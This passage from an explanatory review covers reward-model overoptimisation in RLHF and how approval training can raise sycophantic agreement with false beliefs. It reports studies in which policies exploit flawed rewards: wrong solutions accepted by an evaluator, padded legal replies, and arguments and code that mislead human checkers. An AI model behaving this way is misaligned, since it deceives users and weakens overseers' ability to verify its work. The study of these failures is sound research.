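In their experiments, the KL penalty made the policy stop earlier on the same curve but did not raise the gold score at any given distance from the initial policy. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds, adding the penalty amounts to stopping early. That helps only if developers know where the gold score peaks, and in practice they have no gold score to measure.

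### Human judges, and training without a reward model

OpenAI researchers had already seen the decline with human judges. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts. They optimised policies against one of their earlier reward models, some lightly and some heavily, by varying the strength of the KL penalty. Labellers compared each policy's summaries with those written by the posts' authors. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Under heavier optimisation, labellers liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores became negatively correlated with human preference.

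The decline in the later study is therefore unlikely to have come merely from using one reward model to judge another. Stiennon and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they optimised ROUGE, an automatic score based on word overlap with a reference summary. Quality peaked sooner and at a lower level than with the learned reward models, so learning from preferences still improved on ROUGE.

Direct preference optimisation is also prone to overoptimisation, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured how often GPT-4 preferred a trained policy's answers to human-written ones. The formula used for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a simple quadratic curve. A correction for answer length changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence but did not remove the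 overoptimisation, and may have worsened it.

### New comparisons and more careful selection

Developers often respond by collecting human comparisons of the new policy's answers, retraining the reward model on them and optimising again. This gives the reward model training data on answers to which it previously had to extrapolate. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by assuming that a and b stay constant and that the distances covered in each round add up. Splitting a total distance d into k equal rounds then adds b·d·log k to the gold score. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and d = 4, the gold score rises by about 1.2 if the policy covers the distance in one round and by 4 if it takes four.

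Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with small models and a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round, but for most methods the gains diminished after the third. Some overoptimisation remained after the fourth round with every design they used. Training each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked much better than using only the latest ones. Restarting the policy from its original version each round was also robust, though it limited how much the policy could improve. Policies that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover from overoptimisation in that round.

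The same gold model produced every new label in this experiment, so more rounds could correct the proxy's errors in predicting the gold score, but not errors in the gold score itself. New comparisons from human raters would likewise repeat any mistake the raters share.

Another response is to keep the reward model but use it more cautiously. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) focuses on answers that the reward model may wrongly score above or below the policy's average, since training on these pushes the policy in the wrong direction. Reweighting answers by the reliability of that comparison prevented the decline and raised the true reward further.

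With best-of-N, caution can simply mean drawing fewer drafts. Khalaf and colleagues title a theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it allows four outcomes as N increases: true quality may improve throughout, decline throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The list is complete only if quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score increases. For example, let u be a draft's rank by proxy score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and suppose its true quality is u − u¹⁰⁰ + u¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. The selected draft's average quality is 0.82 at N = 10, 0.18 at N = 1,000 and 0.99 at N = 1,000,000. A developer who sees one peak in a small experiment therefore cannot assume that the curve has no other turns.

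Khalaf and colleagues also tested small proxy reward models, using an established reward model as the gold standard. In several runs the gold score rose and then fell. They could avoid the fall by choosing a better number of drafts (N), or by picking a draft at random with higher-scoring drafts more likely to be chosen. Where the proxy disagreed with the gold score throughout, leaving the original policy unchanged worked best. But their tuning method needs true scores for a sample of answers, or at least a judge that developers trust more than the proxy.

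### When a KL penalty protects against errors

Some errors in a reward model waste optimisation without ever making answers worse. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus an error that is independent of quality, and both follow bell curves. Gao and colleagues show that expected quality then always rises with the proxy score, by a fraction

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

of each additional point, where Var is the variance. If the two variances are equal, half of every point is real improvement. Errors of this kind cannot explain a falling gold score. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those on which the proxy was trained. Longer answers might have been better in the training comparisons, for example, so the proxy keeps rewarding length after it has stopped being useful.

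The result also changes if extreme errors are common enough. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) distinguish light-tailed from heavy-tailed scores. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of exceeding a value t falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t, so very high scores are more likely than in a light-tailed one. They proved that if the original policy's proxy scores are heavy-tailed, there are policies with arbitrarily high average proxy scores and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original policy.

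Such a policy almost always answers as usual but occasionally gives an answer with a greatly inflated score. If 1% of its answers score 100 points, the average rises by about one point. The KL divergence from the original policy depends on how rarely that policy gave such answers. The table compares a heavy tail, where the chance of a score exceeding t is 1/t³, with a light one, where it is e⁻ᵗ.

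| Inflated score | How often the new policy produces it | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 answer in 100 | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 1 answer in 10,000 | 0.002 | 1.00 |

In both rows, the average proxy score rises by about one point. With the heavy tail, the KL divergence needed for that rise shrinks towards zero as the scores become more extreme, so a KL penalty cannot prevent the rise. If the inflated scores are pure error, true quality barely changes, because 9,999 answers in 10,000 are the same as before. Kwa and colleagues use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for a soaring proxy score with no improvement in true quality.

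A KL penalty protects against over-optimisation when quality and error are both light-tailed and independent of each other. Kwa and colleagues proved that in this case, if quality has no upper limit, developers can raise it as far as they like by gradually weakening the penalty.

The heavy-tail theorem shows that bad policies exist, but not whether training would find them. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found that the scores were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best sequence was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of about 13, and would have raised the average score by less than 0.03. A more powerful search might find worse cases, but extreme scores do not seem to have been the main weakness of these two models.

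Light-tailed errors do not guarantee that optimisation is safe, because errors in practice probably depend on quality. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, quality follows a bell curve and the reward model makes errors only on answers within one standard deviation of the average. These errors are light-tailed and average to zero at every level of quality, so a check for overall bias would miss them. But they are large enough that the highest scores go almost entirely to mediocre answers, so selecting for those scores brings average quality back to where it started. Kwa and colleagues suggest that a dependence like this explains the falling curves in the earlier experiments. When a user holds a false belief, the relevant dependence is any tendency for replies that agree with it to score higher.

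### From approval to accuracy

None of the gold scores described so far measures truth. Gao and colleagues' gold model was trained on the choices of InstructGPT's raters, so if the raters preferred confident errors, the model may score them highly, and its score could rise while answers became less accurate. The score could also fall because answers became rambling or repetitive without becoming less accurate. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not capture another source of overoptimisation, the mismatch between the labels and what people really want.

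Replacing the gold model with people does not necessarily help. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested reward models separately on human preferences and on answers with verifiable correctness. To find out which measurements predicted successful training, they then ran the full RLHF process and asked people on a crowdsourcing platform which of the resulting models they preferred. They therefore still judged success by approval, although they had also measured correctness.

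Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to rate accuracy, defined as how far a summary's statements appeared in the original post. Their final policies, trained on human feedback, scored higher than those trained only on example summaries, but they did not report accuracy for the overoptimised policies. Summarising is also a favourable case, because the labeller can check every statement against the post.

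Mathematics and exam questions allow a stricter test because each answer is right or wrong regardless of a judge's opinion. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, tracked accuracy as they increased the number of drafts. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, selecting with OASST, the smallest of four reward models, raised accuracy and then lowered it, while the reward kept rising. They repeated the test with the other reward models, using the mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU and harder problems from the MATH collection. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy for Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, when each reward model was used to choose among 8,192 drafts.

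| Reward model | Parameters | GSM8K | MMLU mathematics and chemistry | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6 ± 1.1 | −5.6 ± 5.5 | +3.3 ± 4.0 |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1 ± 1.1 | +7.6 ± 6.1 | +15.4 ± 4.3 |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1 ± 1.0 | +25.4 ± 6.1 | +41.7 ± 4.4 |
| ArmoRM | 7 billion | +13.1 ± 1.0 | +16.2 ± 6.4 | +21.7 ± 4.2 |

Overoptimisation can therefore reduce accuracy, but better reward models still improved it under heavy selection. The table compares only the largest N with the original policy, so some of these gains may have been larger at a smaller N. A more cautious selection rule that limits the influence of rare high-scoring drafts turned OASST's loss on GSM8K into a change of about +0.9%, within the margin of error.

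Accuracy can also collapse during training. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward came from a language model's answers to questions about each solution. Accuracy improved strongly at first. When training continued long after accuracy had levelled off, it dropped sharply while the reward kept increasing, because the policy had learned to write wrong solutions that the evaluator accepted. Giving the evaluator the correct answer for just 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse. The evaluator was supposed to reward good reasoning, so errors in judging were enough to cause this failure without anyone preferring a pleasing falsehood.

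These tests mostly concern problem solving, and there is less evidence along the curve for ordinary factual prose. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation* (2023) reports FActScore results for several checkpoints from reinforcement learning. FActScore breaks a text into short claims and calculates the share that a reference source supports. Every checkpoint scored below the supervised model from which training started, though the drop was smaller when the researchers trained only a small set of added weights and left the rest of the model fixed. This differs from the usual rise and fall, because stopping at any of the tested checkpoints would still have left factual precision below its original level.

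*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) compares long answers from Qwen3-8B, an open model, before and after reinforcement learning with a language model judging general quality. The share of incorrect claims rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. The increase is small, and two measurements cannot show whether accuracy improved before it declined.

A fall in accuracy does not always mean more false statements. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a hand-written reward for citations, legal jargon and length. Correctness had no effect on the reward. Accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50% to 7.2%, but wrong answers also fell, from 40% to about 4%, because the model had mostly stopped giving a verdict. Its replies grew to the 256-token limit, which often cut them off before the line meant for the answer. About 35 replies still contained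 a verdict, and 65.7% of those were correct, compared with 55.6% before training, but a sample this small is weak evidence of improvement.

Accuracy collapsed, but the number of wrong verdicts also fell sharply, so a developer who tracked only one of these measures would be misled. Neither measure covers the rest of the reply. The average number of citations rose from 0.06 to 0.61 per reply, and every case name the researchers extracted from one set of these replies passed their check for a plausible format. That check cannot distinguish real cases from invented ones, so the replies may contain false statements that the accuracy score does not measure.

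## When optimisation increases agreement with false beliefs

Suppose a user asks whether muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising, and adds that it probably does. It doesn't, but some of a model's possible replies agree with the user. If those replies tend to score higher than the corrections, optimisation will make them more common. Shapira and colleagues derived a formula for how much more common they become, then traced the difference in scores to the raters' choices.

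### How optimisation changes the rate of agreement

The best possible policy under a KL penalty gives each reply y the weight exp(k·r(y)), where r(y) is its score and k, the inverse of the penalty's weight, is the strength of optimisation. The new rate of any behaviour is its weighted average over the original policy's replies. Subtracting the original rate gives

change in rate = Cov(behaviour, weight) / (average weight)

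Cov is the covariance across the original policy's replies to one prompt. It is positive when replies that show the behaviour have larger weights on average than replies that don't. Since the average weight is always positive, optimisation makes the behaviour more common exactly when this covariance is positive.

A reply either agrees with the false belief or corrects it, which simplifies the formula. Let p be the original probability of agreeing, m₁ the average weight of agreeing replies and m₀ the average weight of corrections. Then

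new rate = p·m₁ / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀)

change in rate = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀)

The table works through the simplest case, in which all agreeing replies have one score and all corrections another.

| Original rate of agreement | Score for agreeing | Score for correcting | Rate at k = 1 | Rate at k = 2 | Rate at k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 | 0 | 54% | 76% | 98% |
| 30% | 0 | 1 | 14% | 5% | 0.3% |
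| 1% | 1 | 0 | 2.7% | 6.9% | 60% |

The first two rows differ only in which kind of reply the reward model scores higher. Optimisation raises agreement with false beliefs from 30% to 54%, but the same optimisation lowers it to 14% when the scores are swapped.

In the third row the policy almost always corrects the user, so p(1 − p) is close to zero and agreement reaches only 2.7% at k = 1. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a policy that stays confident in a fact regardless of what the user thinks is protected from this effect. The protection is limited, because in this example each unit of strength multiplies the odds of agreement by about 2.7 whatever their starting value, and at k = 5 the rate reaches 60%.

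Models can also give up correct answers they are confident in, depending on when the user disagrees. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models from five families on multiple-choice questions. They measured a model's confidence as the gap between the probability it gave its answer and the probability it gave the wrong option the user would suggest. When the suggestion came with the question, models rarely gave up the most confident fifth of their correct answers. But when the user replied to the model's answer with "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong option, most of the models trained as assistants gave up confident answers almost as readily as weak ones. OLMo-2 gave up all of its most confident answers, while Qwen2.5 Instruct, the exception, gave up about a quarter.

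In the formula, p is the probability that the model agrees, given everything the user has said so far. This probability can be high even when the model answers the neutral question confidently, and it can be high before any preference training. Yao and colleagues found that Tülu 3 gave in to a bare "Are you sure?" challenge more often after its supervised training than after the preference training that followed.

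### Weak and strong pressure

When k is small, exp(k·r) is approximately 1 + k·r, and the change in the rate of agreement is approximately

k · p(1 − p) · (average score for agreeing − average score for correcting)

The difference in brackets is the reward tilt. Under weak optimisation pressure, agreement with a false belief rises if the tilt is positive and falls if it is negative. In an average over many prompts, each prompt counts in proportion to p(1 − p), so prompts with p near 1/2 matter most.

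Under stronger pressure, a few very high scores can outweigh the average. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 95% of agreeing replies score 0 and the remaining 5%, which are unusually persuasive, score 3. The average agreeing reply scores 0.15, so weak pressure favours correction. If 30% of replies originally agree, that share falls to 24% at k = 1 but rises to 55% at k = 2, because the persuasive replies have become much more probable. Shapira and colleagues give an example of the opposite reversal, in which rare, high-scoring corrections eventually reduce agreement.

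Best-of-N sampling behaves similarly. It weights each reply by N·U^(N−1), where U is the share of the original policy's replies that score no higher. If every agreeing draft outscores every correction, the selected draft agrees unless all N drafts are corrections. When 30% of the original policy's replies agree, the selected draft agrees 76% of the time with four drafts and 97% with ten. When only 1% agree, it agrees 10% of the time with ten drafts and 63% with a hundred. This formula is exact, whereas the formula for training describes an ideal that real training only approaches.

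### How raters' choices create the tilt

Optimisation can amplify a reward tilt but does not create one, so Shapira and colleagues looked for its source in raters' comparisons of replies. Only comparisons between an agreeing reply and a correction matter directly, since choosing between two agreeing replies doesn't show whether the rater prefers agreement or correction. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' choices and the developers have unlimited data, the reward tilt equals the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing reply, averaged over these mixed pairs.

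Even a mild preference for agreement among raters can have a large effect. If raters choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time in every mixed pair, the tilt is 0.41, which at k = 5 raises agreement from 30% to 76%.

Raters can prefer agreement to correction in most comparisons even when the average log-odds of that preference are negative. Suppose 90% of agreeing replies each beat corrections 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so fawning that raters choose them only 1% of the time. Raters then favour agreement in 54% of comparisons between an agreeing reply and a correction. But the log-odds for the fawning replies are about −4.6, which pulls the average down to −0.09, so very weak optimisation would slightly reduce agreement.

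This example is fragile, however. At k = 1, the fawning replies almost disappear, the other agreeing replies become more common, and agreement rises from 30% to 37%. The outcome is very different if the lopsided votes come from excellent corrections instead, with a tenth of the corrections beating agreeing replies 99% of the time and the rest losing 60% of the time. Raters again favour agreement in 54% of comparisons, but at k = 1 agreement falls to 4%. Developers would need to know how decisively particular replies win, as well as how often agreement wins overall.

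Raters' preferences may also be inconsistent in ways that no set of scores can reproduce. Shapira and colleagues constructed a case with four replies in which the raters' average log-odds favoured agreement by 0.32, but the fitted reward model favoured correction by 0.07. They proved that the gap between the two is limited if the reward model predicts the raters' choices well. For instance, if all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the predictions are off by two percentage points on average, the reward model's tilt towards agreement can fall below the raters' average log-odds by at most 0.22.

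Collecting prompts from both sides of an issue does not remove the bias towards whatever the user believes. Raters who favour supportive replies can choose a reply that agrees with one user and then a reply that agrees with another user who believes the opposite, and both choices train the reward model to score agreement highly.

Raters may also prefer a false reply because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, without testing it, that this makes the bias strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, as happens in products trained on user ratings. An independent rater is less likely to have the same misconception.

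*From Preference Data to Personalization* reports on comparisons in which the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. In Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote on answers to their own prompts, voters preferred the more validating answer 23.4 percentage points more often than the less validating one. In Community Alignment, a collection designed to capture diverse values, the difference was −2.3 points. That fits the conjecture, but the collections also differ in their users, topics and instructions. Across all topics, preferred answers in Chatbot Arena showed unwarranted agreement only 2.0 points more often than rejected ones, and the difference was no smaller in Anthropic's data (2.3 points), where crowdworkers did the rating. A proper test would have both the people who wrote the prompts and independent raters judge the same answers.

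### How often reward models favour agreement

To measure how strongly reward models favour agreement with the user, Shapira and colleagues turned questions from factual benchmarks such as TruthfulQA and TriviaQA into prompts in which the user either suggested an answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to put accuracy first. Three open reward models then scored all 128 replies. These models had roughly 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters and were trained on human comparisons.

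On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the average agreeing reply outscored the average correction. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer and similar for all three reward models. These models are small and old by current standards, but the newer ones that Fein and colleagues tested also often gave higher scores to replies that agreed with a user's wrong suggestion.

Some of the measured tilt may come from style, because the two instructions could have produced replies that differed in length, warmth or confidence. Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or the intensity of sentiment. Agreeing with the user was also not always a factual error. In one of three prompts they picked at random to illustrate the scores, the user asks for the assistant's favourite colour and guesses blue.

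They next tested whether the tilt predicts behaviour. They divided the prompts by the sign of the tilt and applied best-of-N to a different language model, which had received only supervised training. As the number of drafts increased, agreement rose on the prompts with a positive tilt and fell on those with a negative one. This was partly guaranteed, because the same reward model measured the tilt and selected the drafts. The test does show that a tilt measured on replies written on instruction carries over to replies that another model writes without such instructions.

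On the remaining 60% to 70% of prompts, therefore, the same pressure favours correction. An overall average can hide both effects. Suppose the tilt is +1 on 35% of prompts and −1 on the rest, and the policy initially agrees 30% of the time on every prompt. At k = 2, agreement rises to 76% on the first group and falls to 5% on the second, but the overall rate is still 30%. A benchmark would show no change, even though the policy now usually agrees with users who hold certain misconceptions.

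The version of the language model trained with reinforcement learning agreed with users more often overall than the supervised version of the same model. This is a single comparison between two released models, and it does not establish that rewarding agreement caused the difference.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* describes a more direct test, in which researchers deliberately changed the reward used to train Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, with a language model as the judge. They picked 20 values that seemed likely to encourage agreement, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had another model write two grading rubrics for each, one emphasising the value and one emphasising its opposite. They did not tell that model to reward sycophancy, but its rubric for social harmony rewarded avoiding contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong".

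After 1,000 training steps, the policy trained to emphasise a value agreed inappropriately more often than its counterpart in all 20 pairs. The average rates were 39.9% and 36.9%, compared with 37.9% for a neutral rubric. The gap grew from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 1.1 at step 250 and 3.0 at the end, as one would expect if optimisation were amplifying a bias. The effect was modest even though the researchers selected values likely to produce it, and for 20 values chosen at random the differences went in both directions. The experiment complicates a suggestion by Shapira and colleagues that feedback based on explicit rules or other models could avoid raters' biases, because a written rule can introduce its own bias.

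### Agreement without biased comparisons

The theory by Shapira and colleagues assumes that the reward model has unlimited data and can give any reply any score, and that training reaches the exact optimum separately for every prompt. In practice, reward models learn from a limited set of comparisons, and a policy uses the same network for all prompts, so training on one kind of conversation can change its behaviour in another. Overoptimisation may also alter the predicted effects.

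Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied OLMo 3, an open model whose developers released its training data. They asked it multiple-choice questions that it answered correctly, then challenged each answer. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before direct preference optimisation (DPO) and 32% of the time afterwards.

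The preference data did not reward agreement with false beliefs. When exactly one of two replies endorsed a user's premise, that reply was preferred 87.3% of the time if the premise was true, but only 10.6% of the time if it was false. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and a search found no case of a model abandoning a correct answer under pressure. A developer who audited these comparisons for rater bias would have expected agreement with false beliefs to fall.

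Blank and colleagues traced the increase to the models that wrote the replies. In half of the data, the preferred reply always came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The larger model wrote better replies but gave in to challenges 22.5 times as often. DPO trains a policy to become more like the model whose replies are preferred and less like the other, apparently even in ways that no single comparison reveals. A policy trained on only this half of the data gave in 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% when the labels were swapped. Across 15 policies trained with different pairs of models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' rates of giving in explained about three-quarters of the variation in the result.

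Removing suspicious examples barely helped, even when Blank and colleagues removed 60,000. The same training stage slightly reduced the rate of agreement with false beliefs in Tülu 3, whose preference data came from a wider pool of models.

These results don't contradict the covariance formula, which applies to whatever reward the policy ends up optimising. DPO's implicit reward could favour giving in to a challenge even though the data contain hardly any challenges. The results do show that a tilt towards agreement can have sources other than biased raters. Blank and colleagues tested only policies with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and only on multiple-choice questions.

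### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

If developers know the tilt, they can cancel it. Suppose they subtract λ from the score of every reply that agrees with a false belief. This multiplies the weight of those replies by exp(−k·λ) and leaves the corrections alone. The rate of agreement stays where it started if the two average weights are then equal:

exp(−k·λ) · m₁ = m₀, which gives λ = (1/k) · log(m₁/m₀)

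If m₁ is no larger than m₀, optimisation does not increase agreement and λ is zero. In the first row of the table, where agreement scores one point higher, λ is 1 at every strength. In the example with a few persuasive false replies, λ is zero at k = 1 and about 0.53 at k = 2. A developer who changes the strength of optimisation therefore has to recalculate the penalty.

Shapira and colleagues proved that, of all policies that agree with the false belief no more often than the original policy, this correction produces the one with the smallest KL divergence from the ordinary RLHF policy. The correction only prevents agreement from increasing, so a model that agreed with a misconception 30% of the time before training will still do so 30% of the time afterwards.

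Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take too much computation, so they also propose a single penalty for all prompts with a false belief, set to keep the average rate of agreement from rising, which is a weaker guarantee. In the example where agreement rose to 76% on some prompts and fell to 5% on others, the average hardly moved, so the single penalty would be close to zero and agreement on the first group would stay near 76%.

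Shapira and colleagues did not test their correction, but an earlier experiment used a penalty of the same form. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recognise sycophantic replies from a reward model's internal activations. They subtracted a multiple of the probe's output from the reward. They then asked a chat model for feedback on 300 poems, telling it that the user liked or disliked each one, and selected the draft with the highest reward from up to 32. Drawing more drafts made the feedback follow the user's opinion more closely with the ordinary reward, but less closely with the penalty.

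Feedback on poems is an easier case than factual questions, because the assistant's opinion of any poem shouldn't depend on the user's. To penalise only agreement with false claims, developers need to detect agreement and also know which claims are false, at least for the training prompts.

Unwarranted agreement is difficult to detect. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a language model given information about each claim's validity matched the majority verdict of human labellers on 92% of 299 replies. However, on 28,402 replies from ordinary preference data, three language models using the same instructions flagged between 31% and 42% as inappropriate agreement, and any two models gave the same verdict on only 71% to 78% of replies. A policy optimised against such a detector could learn to agree in ways the detector misses, for example by drafting the essay a user asked for without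 mentioning that its central claim is false.

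## Experiments that measured truthfulness before and after training on approval

The most direct way to find out whether approval training makes a model less truthful is to test the same model before and after it. Published experiments have started from pretrained models, models fine-tuned on example answers, and finished assistants, which differ in how truthful they already are. Truthfulness fell in some of these experiments and rose in others.

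### Early gains in truthfulness

In the best-known result in favour of approval training, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) compared InstructGPT with GPT-3, the pretrained model it was fine-tuned from. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. One question is whether more people are alive today than have died in the past. InstructGPT's answers were both truthful and informative about twice as often as GPT-3's. Informativeness matters because a model that always replies "I have no comment" never says anything false.

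InstructGPT scored higher than GPT-3 even when the prompt did not tell the models to be truthful. The exception was the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, which scored slightly below a GPT-3 model of the same size. When the prompt told both models to decline if they were unsure, InstructGPT tended to give true but uninformative replies, while GPT-3 more often stated a falsehood.

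Ouyang and colleagues also looked for invented content in tasks such as summarising, where a reply should contain only information from the prompt. Labellers found it in 41% of GPT-3's replies and 21% of InstructGPT's.

OpenAI's announcement of the model, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), included results for the intermediate model, which had been trained on example answers but not yet with a reward model. Its figures combine several model sizes, so they differ slightly from the paper's.

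| Measure | GPT-3 | After example answers | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |
| Replies with invented content (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |

The finished model did better than GPT-3 on both measures. It scored twice as high on TruthfulQA as the intermediate model but invented content more than twice as often. The example answers therefore account for most of the reduction in invented content, and the reinforcement learning step reversed part of it. This reversal may be partly because raters put helpfulness first when they compared answers for training, but OpenAI did not isolate the cause.

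### Similar accuracy, worse calibration

A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) again compared a pretrained model with the finished one. RLHF greatly improved GPT-4's TruthfulQA score but hardly changed its average score on the multiple-choice parts of a collection of exams, which was 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after.

Calibration became much worse. On a subset of MMLU, the average gap between the model's probabilities and its accuracy grew from 0.7 percentage points in the pretrained model to 7.4 points after training.

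OpenAI did not explain the change, but optimisation against a reward can produce this pattern. Suppose a model gives one of two options a probability of 70%, and is right on 70% of such questions. If the reward for that option is one point higher than for the other, the optimal policy under a KL penalty of weight β raises its probability to 86% at β = 1 and to 95% at β = 0.5. The model still picks the same option and is still right 70% of the time, but it is now overconfident.

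The result shows that a test of accuracy alone can miss a large change in how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Users of the chat assistant don't see these internal probabilities, and the result doesn't show how well GPT-4 expressed doubt in words.

### Losses in small open models

In *More RLHF, More Trust*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) ran a more controlled comparison on three Pythia models and Llama-7B, all open models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred replies from about 100,000 comparisons in Anthropic's public preference data, then trained one copy of the fine-tuned model with reinforcement learning and another with DPO. They tested the models at every stage.

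They used TruthfulQA too, but in a multiple-choice version that asked the model to repeat the correct option from a list of four or five. Accuracy fell in all four models with both methods, by an average of 25%. This is a relative change, so a 25% drop would take a model from 40% accuracy to 30%.

Most of the loss of accuracy came from the first stage, before any reward model or DPO was used. Approval already influenced this stage, because the models learned to imitate replies that crowdworkers had chosen. But a language model had written those replies, and imitating its text could lower accuracy whatever the crowdworkers preferred. Fine-tuning a model on the rejected replies would have helped to separate the two explanations, but Li and colleagues did not do this.

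The researchers estimated how much each training example contributed to the change. For the largest Pythia model, a small number of examples seemed to account for most of the first stage's effect on truthfulness. The estimates rely on several approximations, and the researchers did not check them by retraining the model without those examples.

The test may also have measured how well the models followed the answer format. Before any fine-tuning, the smallest Pythia model failed to repeat one of the options on about 8% of questions. Li and colleagues report this failure rate only for the original models. If fine-tuning on conversations made the models more likely to answer in their own words, some of the measured drop in truthfulness could be a change in style.

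In another test, Li and colleagues asked each model whether it agreed with 1,152 statements expressing stereotypes. Agreement rose from less than 40% to more than 80% after training, again mostly in the first stage. The researchers suggest that the models learned from the preference data to agree with whatever a user claims.

The models' output also became more predictable at each stage. Llama-7B's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between, fell from 6.38 to 6.10 after fine-tuning and to 5.72 after reinforcement learning. Such narrowing could make a model overconfident, but it was measured on prompts designed to test for offensive language rather than on factual questions.

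### Wrong answers that convince people

Accuracy can also stay the same while errors become harder to notice. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with human evaluators on two tasks. In one, Llama-2-7B chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, DeepSeek-Coder-7B wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems.

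The 35 people who evaluated answers about stories were experienced readers. They had three minutes per answer and could consult the story, but it was typically about 5,000 tokens long, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. The ten people who evaluated programs were students who knew Python. They had ten minutes per program and could run the code on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

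Wen and colleagues trained the story model in two separate runs, one with a reward model based on people's judgements of similar answers and the other with a general reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

| Training run | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
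|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, specialised reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the runs. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase doesn't come from a change in which questions it got wrong. The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs written after training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so reduced effort doesn't explain the increase either.

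The evaluators' explanations indicate what changed. Before training, the story model sometimes argued for one option and then switched to the other, or invented evidence that was obviously irrelevant. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence, which included statistics, was more believable. The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic. One wrong program from the trained model passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests but every test its evaluator wrote. The earlier model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but was laid out clearly enough for the evaluator to find the mistake.

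Wen and colleagues also trained both models with a reward for being correct. Correctness improved, and approval of wrong answers increased much less than with the imperfect rewards. This supports their view that the imperfect rewards caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

Their claim that this happens in ordinary RLHF is more doubtful. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code cut the text given to the story model to about 480 tokens during training. GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of the examples as no longer containing enough information to determine the answer. The reward models received none of the story. After Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the model chose the same option about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

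Under those conditions, the model usually couldn't work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, so training could reward little besides plausible arguments.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the run that used the general reward model, but gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model and the reasoning but shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full story explains much of the improvement. Even with the shortened stories, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original decline also depended on the older model or the lack of reasoning.

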